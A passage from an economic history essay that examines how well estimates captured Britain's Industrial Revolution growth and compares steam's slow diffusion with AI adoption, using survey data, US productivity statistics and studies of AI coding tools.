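However, patent counts measure invention imperfectly. Watt's separate condenser counts as one patent, and so does a trivial improvement to a buckle. Samuel Crompton never patented his mule, one of the most important inventions of the century, so the count omits it. Patents were expensive, and applicants had to take the paperwork through several offices, which discouraged inventors who had little money or expected small profits. As markets grew, the same invention became more worth protecting, so patents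 could increase faster than inventions. *Patents in the Long Run* quotes the economist Zvi Griliches's warning that patents are "not a constant-yardstick indicator" of invention.

Even a perfect count of inventions would not measure output. Handloom weavers went on working for decades after Cartwright patented his power loom. Berg and Hudson themselves note that productivity growth followed the acceleration in patenting by about forty years, as one would expect if inventions took time to improve and spread. The patent record therefore supports delay as an explanation for Britain's slow measured growth, and provides no evidence that the estimates missed gains that had already arrived.

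### New goods and the price of light

Price indices are a more likely source of missed growth. The usual index follows the price of the same item over time, which works well for wheat but badly when people replace one product with another that does the job better.

Suppose a shilling buys ten hours of candlelight, and someone invents a lamp that gives ten times as much light for the same shilling. A statistician who tracks the price of candles and later switches to the price of lamps records no change in prices, even though light now costs 90% less. Berg and Hudson add that a new product often starts out expensive and quickly becomes cheap, so a statistician who adds it to the index late also misses the fall in its price.

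The Industrial Revolution produced many goods of this kind. *Precocious Albion*, by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, mentions the marine chronometer, coloured jasper pottery, chlorine bleaching and gaslighting. A chronometer let sailors find their longitude, a service nobody could buy at any price when only earlier navigational instruments existed.

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus measured the error for one service, lighting. He chose it because candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs all provide illumination, which has not itself changed. He estimated how much light each device produced from its fuel and calculated the cost of a given quantity of light. He called this the "true" price, traced it back to Babylonian times and compared it with a conventional price index for lighting.

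He found that the conventional index had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. His labour series covers 1800–1992, according to Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018). Over 192 years, an overstatement of that size averages 3.6–3.9% a year.

The effect on total growth depends on how much people spent on light:

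Growth missed = share of spending × annual error in the price

If households spent 1% of their income on lighting, the error lowers measured growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year. This is probably too high for 1760–1830, because Nordhaus's average includes electric light, which nobody could buy in 1830. Lighting is also an extreme case. A pound of bread fed a family about as well in 1830 as in 1760, and most households spent much more on food than on candles.

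### How much growth could be missing

Measured output per person grew by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1830. No published study gives a single corrected rate for the period, but the published figures are enough to work out how large the corrections could be.

| Possible correction | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Industry grew at the top of Feinstein and Thomas's range | 0.2 |
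| Productivity in other traded manufactures grew by 0.2–0.5% a year | 0.04–0.10 |
| Light, at 1% of spending | 0.04 |
| Goods that improved as fast as light, at 5% of spending | 0.2 |

The correction for industry assumes that industry made up about a third of the economy and grew by 2.5% a year, instead of the Crafts-Harley rate of 1.96% for 1780–1801. It already includes any faster progress in the other traded manufactures. Nobody has measured what share of spending went on goods that improved as fast as light, so the assumed share of 5%, which includes light itself, is only an illustration. Adding 0.2 points for industry and 0.2 for new goods raises growth per person from 0.3% to 0.7% a year. Over seventy years, income per person then rises by about 63% instead of about 25%.

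This would more than double the measured rate, but the correction for industry is hard to accept. If furniture-makers and metalworkers had produced far more than estimated, incomes would have risen faster than the wages, rents and profits in Antràs and Voth's data. The correction for new goods could still be right, because Antràs and Voth's price index would miss the same improvements. Without the correction for industry, growth per person is about 0.5% a year.

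The wage evidence could miss some productivity growth in export industries even if the price index is accurate. Consumer prices do not include exports, so if British mills sold cheaper cotton cloth abroad, foreign customers got part of the benefit. In Harley and Crafts's figures, cotton exports equalled about 6% of British national income in 1841, and the price of cotton goods had fallen by about 2.8% a year relative to wages since 1770. Even if exports had been that large throughout the period, the wage evidence would understate productivity growth by only about 0.17 percentage points a year. The true figure is much lower, because Britain exported hardly any cotton in 1770. This gain also went to foreigners, so it did not make the British any richer.

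Services are the largest part of the economy for which there is still little direct evidence. To double the growth of output per person to 0.6% a year on their own, they would have had to grow almost 0.9 percentage points a year faster than estimated. Because estimates for the mid-nineteenth century are fairly settled, as Wrigley notes, services in 1760 would have to have been about 45% smaller than currently estimated. That is hard to believe of a country that already had London's banks, shops and port.

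Some corrections would also lower the estimate of growth. If English farming improved much less than Crafts and Harley supposed, estimated growth in income per person between 1760 and 1860 would fall from 65% to about 31%. Slow-growing agriculture would then have made up a larger share of the economy at the start, and fast-growing industry a smaller one.

The estimates probably miss 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points of annual growth, mostly from new and better goods. That is large compared with the measured 0.3%, but adding it still leaves Britain growing at a quarter of the modern American rate. Most of the slowness is real, so aggregation, population growth and delay have to explain it.

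For the old estimates to be right, the revised ones would have to contain a far larger error. Deane and Cole's figures imply that output per person grew by 0.9% a year, about 0.6 points more than the revised figures. If unrecorded improvements in industrial goods explained the whole difference, the quality of those goods would have had to rise by about 1.7% a year. By 1830 everything that British industry made, including beer, bread and boots, would have had to be more than three times as good as in 1760, without the price indices recording any of the improvement.

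## Whether AI is spreading faster than steam did

Delay may help to explain Britain's slow growth before 1830. If so, the delay should be shorter for AI if it spreads faster than steam did, but the evidence on its speed seems to conflict. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people took it up within three years. Yet most business executives report that AI has had no effect on their firms' productivity. Both can be true because a technology can have many users long before it changes how much they produce.

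### Four meanings of diffusion

Writers on AI use "diffusion" for at least four stages:

- First use: a person or firm has tried the technology or uses it occasionally.
- Frequent use: people rely on it for a substantial part of their work.
- Reorganised work: firms change jobs, premises or procedures to suit it.
- Measurable output: it adds enough to production for economists to detect.

Decades can pass between a technology's first use and its measurable effect on growth. By 1800 steam already supplied a fifth of Britain's mechanical power but had added almost nothing to growth. A fair comparison of steam and AI therefore uses the same stage for both. ChatGPT took three years to reach 800 million weekly users, and steam took about sixty to affect growth. This twentyfold difference doesn't show how much faster AI is spreading, because it compares the use of AI with steam's effect on growth.

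Studies of historical lags often concern the early stages of adoption. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), estimated when fifteen technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. AI has almost eliminated this lag, since people in many countries could use ChatGPT as soon as it was released. But Britain never had to wait for steam engines from abroad, so its delay came in the later stages of adoption.

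### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. Its sample has 1.2 million firms, and each survey in late 2025 received about 20,000 responses, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

The bureau first asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. By this measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a US research group. A restaurant that used AI only for its accounts or advertising could reasonably have answered no. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17.3%. In manufacturing the rate rose by 159%, Allen calculates, because the bureau had changed the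 question.

The survey question has stayed the same since then, and use has risen. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for the survey ending on 3 May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the survey ending on 4 October. The total rise is 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months, about two-thirds of it after early May.

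Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms were using AI. In the United States the share was 78%, when the Census figure was about 18%.

Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most. The 78% figure weights firms by number of employees, whereas the 18% figure counts every firm equally. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own answers by employment and gets only 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 60-point gap. Differences in the survey questions probably explain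 much of the rest. The executives chose from a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing, and a firm counted as a user if it had any of them.

A survey of workers gives a figure between the two. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask a nationally representative sample of employed Americans aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI produces text, images or computer code. The share answering yes rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

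The largest user counts come from OpenAI. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026, and over 100 million of them paid or had an employer who paid, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report that compiles the company's announcements. Weekly users doubled from 400 million to 800 million in the eight months to October 2025, but grew by only half over the following year. Someone who asks one question about a recipe can count as a weekly user, so these figures measure first use and do not show how much work people do with AI.

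A few months of flat or falling survey results are weak evidence that a technology has stopped spreading. AI adoption appeared to stall in late 2025, but later figures contradict the idea of a lasting stall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the Census data that the employment-weighted adoption rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest businesses. Another survey, by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, showed use at work falling from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. By October 2026, however, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI when asked the broader question, according to a chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

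### How much people use it

People who use AI at work mostly use it for a small part of their working time. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports further results from the survey by Bick and colleagues, who also publish a series on hours saved, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*:

| Measure | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
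| Work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The first row starts in the third quarter of 2024, and the last row starts in the fourth. The hours are shares of all workers' time, including workers who never use AI. In a forty-hour week, the average worker uses AI for about two and a half hours and saves about fifty minutes. The saving is based on users' own estimates of how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Few people can know this accurately, and nobody checks their answers.

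Executives use AI even less than this average. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, they averaged 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use AI at all. But use is growing quickly. The average among British executives rose from 0.9 hours a week to 1.4 in less than a year.

In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and his co-authors also measured use task by task. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations. The workers said which tasks they performed, and those who used AI said which ones it regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by most of the people who performed them. The highest rate, 61%, was for reading documents to gather technical information.

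Steam power was still concentrated in mining and cotton textiles in 1870, whereas AI already helps a little in a very wide range of occupations. Growth from AI therefore does not depend on a few small industries expanding, as Britain's growth did. It can rise quickly if people who already use AI for one or two tasks start using it for five or six.

The survey gives some reason to expect this. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people doing similar work. Bick and his co-authors suggest that learning to use AI takes effort, and that people who make the effort then find more uses for it. The pattern could also arise because the keenest people started first.

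### Reorganised work and reported effects

Most firms that use AI have changed little else. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions the Census Bureau asks about, such as marketing or information technology. Two-thirds of these firms use AI only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. Only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI.

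A survey of small businesses shows a similar gap between using AI and building it into the business. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, surveyed 2,473 people who had taken part in its training programme for American small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, which is about 15% of the firms surveyed. The owners judged for themselves what full integration meant. They had also sought out training in how to run a business, so the average small firm has probably adopted AI less.

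Executives see few results, which is unsurprising given how little has changed. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The researchers calculated an average productivity increase of 0.29% over the three years, counting a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

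Executives may not notice a small effect. The survey defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee, which can change by several per cent a year for reasons unrelated to AI. If employees save fifty minutes a week and spend them on more careful work or longer breaks, sales per employee do not rise. The answers are good evidence against large effects at most firms, but they cannot rule out gains of 1% or 2%.

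The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year. About 60% of them expect no effect from AI over that period, so the average depends on an optimistic minority. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in these surveys have forecast their own firms' sales and employment well. Firms have also become good at forecasting whether they will use AI. In late 2025 just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed (2026), summarising a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. But accurate forecasts of sales, employment and AI use do not show whether executives can predict how a new technology will affect productivity.

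### What is different about software

Steam needed an engine at every site, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own.

Early steam spread slowly mainly because firms had to wait for a machine worth buying. That wait is shorter for AI because a firm can try a model for the price of a subscription, and new models come out often. If one fails at a task, the firm can try the next.

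AI still requires new equipment, but the supplier builds it rather than the user. AI companies need data centres, specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In late 2025 Mint put big technology firms' planned spending on this infrastructure at $5 trillion by 2030, and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that they would need revenues of about $650 billion a year to justify it. One data centre can serve customers in thousands of offices, which is much quicker than installing a machine in each. But customers then depend on central capacity, a risk that steam users did not face. If suppliers cannot get enough chips or power, they have to raise prices or ration use for everyone, and heavy users, whose work changes most, will be affected first.

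As with steam, using AI for physical work requires a machine at every site. The workers in the St. Louis Fed survey reported no use of AI for driving trucks, collecting biological specimens from patients or presenting menus to customers. Kishtainy cites Nordhaus, who studied whether AI could bring about unlimited productivity growth and found that most of the necessary conditions were far from being met. Kishtainy argues that this is because much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. An AI system that could do these things would need a robot body, which someone would have to manufacture, deliver and maintain, so AI could spread to such work more as engines did than as software does.

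Even in office work, access to a technology is only part of adopting it. The internet already had most of the advantages people now attribute to AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, discuss a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Firms in small towns and rural areas took up email and web browsing, which needed little expertise, at least as readily as firms in big cities. Big-city firms were more likely to adopt the advanced systems that coordinated purchasing, production and customer records, which took expertise to install. Devising new processes to suit a technology, which economists call co-invention, costs some firms much more than others.

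Electronic medical records took several years to lower costs at hospitals in places with many workers skilled in health software. Hospitals without access to such workers lacked the skills to fit the records into their work, and six years after adopting them still had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

### The case for slow change, and the replies

Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, describes the obstacles to steam's spread in a post for Roots of Progress (2024). Newcomen's engine of 1712 moved up and down, which suited pumps but not machines that needed to turn. Early factories that wanted steam power did best by using an engine to pump water uphill, where it could drive a waterwheel. Engines were also too heavy for vehicles until engineers could use high-pressure steam, and always too heavy for most farms. Two centuries after Newcomen, farmers were still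 ploughing with horses, and they stopped only after the invention of the petrol engine. Railways increased the number of horses, because passengers and goods still needed them to get to and from the station.

Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. In 2024 he pointed out that AI was unreliable, had little memory and could barely plan or check facts. He expected developers to fix these faults, and they have made rapid progress. By early 2026, according to Mint (2026), the latest models completed complex, time-consuming tasks with little supervision. Comparable faults in steam engines took much longer to fix, so the history of engine design is weak evidence that the transition to AI will take decades. Crawford's argument that people must redesign whole systems around a new technology is stronger, because better models do not automatically remove that need.

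In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people, firms and institutions can only adapt so fast. They also question the common claim that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. That claim is based on the number of users and doesn't account for how many hours they spend with the technology, or for the difference in price, since computers were expensive and anyone can try a chatbot for free.

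Counting users can overstate how fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies, and the evidence on hours of use supports this concern. Someone who tells a survey that they use AI may have opened it only twice that month, whereas buying a computer in the early 1980s or installing a steam engine was a serious commitment.

Rules and the risk of harmful mistakes also slow adoption where AI is technically capable. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants in the St. Louis Fed survey used AI, although a common method of predicting adoption from what a job involves implied 61%. The survey report cites the sensitive records these workers handle. Adoption is not necessarily low in manual jobs, however. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted rate.

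The main argument against expecting slow change is that AI might help to install itself, whereas a steam engine could not design the factory around it. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, could connect a hospital's old database to a new one, rewrite its forms and train its staff. If a shortage of skilled people held back the hospitals with electronic records, an agent that supplied those skills cheaply would remove much of the delay.

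This could shorten the technical part of the work considerably, but some obstacles have nothing to do with skill. Agrawal and colleagues note that insurers that employed their own sales agents adopted the internet faster than those that relied on independent ones. An independent agent could use an insurer's online system to find customers and then sell them a competitor's policy. The insurer needed a new arrangement with its agents, which better software could not provide. An AI agent can draft a contract, but the other side still has to sign it. Managers also have to decide who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake, and they may reasonably want to see how it performs for a year before dismantling the old process.

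If agents were already doing much of the integration, small firms should be catching up with large ones, because small firms have the fewest in-house specialists. There is little sign of this so far. The Census Bureau found that between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Willison's chart shows that use had been rising in every size group by October, but the rate was still 23.8% for firms with 20–49 employees, compared with 40.7% for those with at least 250. This is weak evidence against the reply, because the figures measure only whether a firm uses AI at all, and capable agents are recent.

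Garfinkel offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, and at different times in different areas, because of frictions like those above. He adds that AI would cause an unusually profound change if it eventually replaced human labour in most fields. The frictions mostly arise because people have to learn, agree and reorganise. A firm that uses AI to help its workers faces all of them, whereas a new company staffed largely by AI would avoid many. The British precedent for delay is therefore more relevant to AI as firms use it now than to AI that could run most of a business.

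### When the effect should appear

Steam took about sixty years from Watt's patent of 1769 to make a noticeable contribution to growth. If AI goes through the same stages s times as fast, then:

Year of noticeable effect = starting year + (60 ÷ s)

If AI spreads five times as fast as steam did, the lag would be twelve years. When those twelve years end depends on which year counts as AI's start. Candidates include 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin; 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models; and 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

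| Speed relative to steam | Lag | From 2012 | From 2017 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30 years | 2042 | 2047 | 2052 |
| 5 times | 12 years | 2024 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 10 times | 6 years | 2018 | 2023 | 2028 |

If AI is spreading five times as fast as steam did, its effect is either two years overdue, counting from 2012, or eight years away, counting from ChatGPT. Both estimates measure steam's lag from Watt, who improved a machine that miners had been using for 57 years. The starting points should match, so if 2012 is more like Newcomen's engine than Watt's, steam's lag should be counted from 1712, which makes it about 118 years. A fifth of that is about 24 years, so AI's effect should appear around 2036, close to the 2034 that comes from matching Watt with ChatGPT. The 2024 date comes from combining an early start for AI with a late one for steam.

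Nobody has directly measured whether AI is spreading five times as fast as steam did, but the data on frequent use allow a rough estimate. The share of work hours in which AI helps grew by roughly 30% a year between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Steam horsepower per worker grew by about 4% a year, so on this measure AI is spreading about seven times as fast. However, Mint puts the share at 5.7% in mid-2025, which implies growth of only about 10% over the following year, or two and a half times the rate for steam. A factor of five is plausible, but less than two years of data cannot establish it. Hours in which AI helps are also a much looser measure than horsepower.

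The forecast also depends on how large an effect counts as noticeable. For steam, that threshold was the 0.2 percentage points a year that Crafts estimated for 1830–1850. In the series by Bick and colleagues, the share of work hours that AI saved rose from 1.81% to 2.17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If workers had used all the extra time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.36 points to that year's growth in output per hour. Mint calculated a range of 0.25–0.5 points for the previous year, but called it almost certainly too generous. If workers had used only half the extra time to produce more, AI would have added 0.18 points, almost the same as steam.

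Within four years of ChatGPT's release, AI may therefore have reached the level at which steam became noticeable. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Crafts counted investment in engines and progress in the steam sector, while the survey relies on workers' guesses about their own time. Also, no one in the 1840s noticed steam's 0.2 points, which Crafts calculated more than 150 years later.

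Steam's contribution to growth was largest eighty to a hundred years after Watt's patent. If AI moved five times as fast, its contribution would be largest sixteen to twenty years after it started, or between 2038 and 2042 if it started in 2022. Most of the reorganisation that Crawford, Narayanan and Kapoor describe would have to happen by then.

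## What current productivity statistics can show about AI

American workers estimate that AI saves them about 2% of their working hours. If they used that time to produce more, US output per hour should be growing faster than it did before ChatGPT, and it is. But growth sped up before many firms used generative AI, and other changes in the economy could have had the same effect.

### The latest US figures

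The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates output per hour every quarter for American businesses other than farms. Its preliminary figure for the third quarter of 2026 is growth of 3.6% at an annual rate, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This means output per hour rose by about 0.9% in those three months, which would come to 3.6% if it continued for a year. Over the full year it rose by 2.1% (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

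The BLS often revises its quarterly productivity figures substantially. It first estimated productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8% (Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4*) and later cut the estimate to 1.8% (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). It raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, May 2026), the Oxford researcher Carl Benedikt Frey argued that the headline figures make AI look more productive than it is. He contrasted the 1.8% for the fourth quarter of 2025 with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's adjusted figure, which shows growth of only 0.2% over the year. The adjustment removes the effect of working people and machines harder. For example, a factory that adds a night shift gets more from the same machines without improving its methods.

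Frey described both figures as labour productivity, but the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* lists the adjustment only for TFP, so he seems to have compared one quarter of one measure with a full year of another. The Fed's table allows a fairer comparison because it covers both measures for the same businesses over the same four quarters. All figures are percentages at annual rates, and the last column is their average.

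| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.04 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.10 |
| Intensity of use of labour and capital | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| TFP, adjusted for intensity of use | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.42 |

Output per hour rose by about 2% over the year. Nearly half of that came from extra capital per hour and a more skilled workforce, which leaves TFP growth of 1.1%. More intensive use of people and machines contributed more than 1.1 percentage points, so TFP adjusted for it fell by 0.4%. The contrast is even sharper than the one Frey drew.

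The two negative rates for 2026 amount to a fall of about 1% in six months, but this does not mean that American businesses' methods got worse. Effort cannot be observed directly, so the adjustment for it is an estimate, and any errors in it carry over into adjusted TFP. Growth over a longer period is a more reliable guide. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), an analysis for the San Francisco Fed, reports that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in 2005–2022. TFP growth rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%, so better methods account for about a fifth of the acceleration. In 1996–2004, when computers and the internet were spreading, TFP grew by 2% a year.

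### Data centres

Data centres can raise labour productivity in two ways without any improvement in how firms outside the AI industry work. Spending on their construction counts towards GDP, and once they are running, they are part of the capital that workers use.

The first effect is smaller than the spending suggests. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that goes on imported servers, GDP rises by only $30 million, because statisticians subtract imports. Building the data centre also takes hours of work, so it raises national output per hour only if the people involved produce more per hour than the average worker.

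Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software grew at 9.6% (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up investment in software, computers, data centres and power facilities and subtracts net imports. By this measure, the investment contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the net contribution varied considerably because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

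The second effect is the capital term in Crafts's formula for steam. Li finds that investment and more intensive use together contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth after early 2023, nearly double their contribution in 2005–2022. This kind of growth makes a country richer only while it keeps adding capital.

The boom may also be holding back the rest of the economy, as Williamson thought war borrowing did in Britain. The National Memo's commentary *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that AI is taking builders and equipment away from other uses. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. Many people also blame AI for most of a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, though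 the commentary's writer is unsure. Comparing private interest rates with the government's, as Antràs and Voth did, would miss this effect, because the government's own rate has risen. If AI is displacing other investment, that offsets some of the boom's contribution to growth, but nobody has yet shown how much.

### Jobs and hours

Labour productivity also rises when output grows but hours worked barely change. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US output rose by 2.3% and hours by 0.2%, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish newspaper report on the BLS release.

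The economist Erik Brynjolfsson regards slow hiring with steady growth as a sign that AI is working. According to Fortune (2026), he pointed to a revision that cut the number of jobs the United States added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that output per worker was higher than previously estimated. But the 403,000 jobs removed are only about a quarter of 1% of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls, so the revision raises productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point, for one year only.

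Firms may also have hired few people because few were available. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, says that job creation and labour force growth were both near zero over 2025. A shortage of recruits can temporarily raise average productivity, since new employees usually produce less than experienced ones.

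The count of hours may be wrong too. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) describes how the count can omit unauthorised immigrants. Employers include them in the headcounts they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that the BLS later uses to correct its figures. If the correction removes people who are still working, their output is counted but their hours are not, and measured productivity is too high. In March 2026 the BLS lowered its estimates of hours for six quarters and left output unchanged. Together with growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

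### Whether the industries that use AI have sped up

If AI caused the acceleration, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson (2026) tested this by comparing each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that use more AI, but the correlation is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens it most, because shops became much more productive while using little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern puts him on "thin statistical ice".

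Other studies using industry data are no more conclusive. Li finds that professional services, which use a lot of AI, increased their contribution to productivity growth more than any other industry, but that information, finance and education, which also use a lot, saw no such increase. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the sectors most exposed to AI, but productivity in those sectors was already growing faster before AI. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) conclude that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022 and that AI adoption explains little of the change in each industry's contribution.

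The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small and ChatGPT was several months from release. He notes that people were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often as the pandemic ended. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the faster growth probably has earlier causes.

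Imas is more optimistic in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he keeps updating. Since March 2026 he has held that a large upward revision of the national data shows signs of gains from AI. If he means that month's BLS revision, it came from lower estimates of hours worked, which makes it weaker evidence than a higher estimate of output would be.

Syverson points out that AI could still have taken over from the earlier causes. The industry figures do not rule this out, but they do not show it yet.

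### From code to software

Productivity in one activity can grow very quickly without much effect on the national total, as it did in British cotton. If an activity makes up 4% of output and its productivity grows by 20% a year, doubling in under four years, it adds about 0.8 percentage points to national growth (4% of 20). That is slightly more than the whole rise in US growth from 1.5% to 2.2%.

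Software is the obvious place to look for AI's effect on productivity, since programmers adopted AI early and their tools improved quickly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records of each developer's AI use to compare those who started using a tool with similar developers who had not.

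Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity by commits, the sets of changes that a programmer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that write code in conversation with the programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. The gains were smaller at stages closer to the finished product. The 180% increase in commits came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers make available to users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

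The national total depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that software development is 4% of the economy, that every developer adopts these tools, and that the gains arrive over three years.

| If output means | Total increase | Growth per year | Added to national growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 41% | 1.6 points |
| Projects | 50% | 14% | 0.6 points |
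| Releases | 30% | 9% | 0.4 points |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build, checking it and getting it to customers. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for people. The standard formula for combining two inputs shows how restrictive this is. If both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, then:

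Output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI effort rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. Larger gains require AI to take over some of the human work, which would change the elasticity.

Commits are an imprecise measure of work, since an agent may save many small changes where a person would have saved one large one. Releases can understate the work, because a single release may contain ten improvements, and much of the software that companies write for themselves never reaches an app store. MIT Sloan reports that neither downloads nor user reviews rose in line with releases, which is harder to attribute to measurement problems. People have limited time for apps, so some of the new ones probably took users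 from others.

Frey expects checking to limit AI's gains in many other professions. In his Social Europe article, he calls the burden of checking AI's output the "verification tax". The net gain is the time AI saves in producing a draft minus the time someone needs to check it. He cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers worked about 19% more slowly with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, and Demirer and colleagues find larger effects for newer tools, which suggests that the result is out of date. Checking still takes time, though, and the gap between commits and releases is what one would expect if checking had become the bottleneck.

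### Gains that the statistics miss

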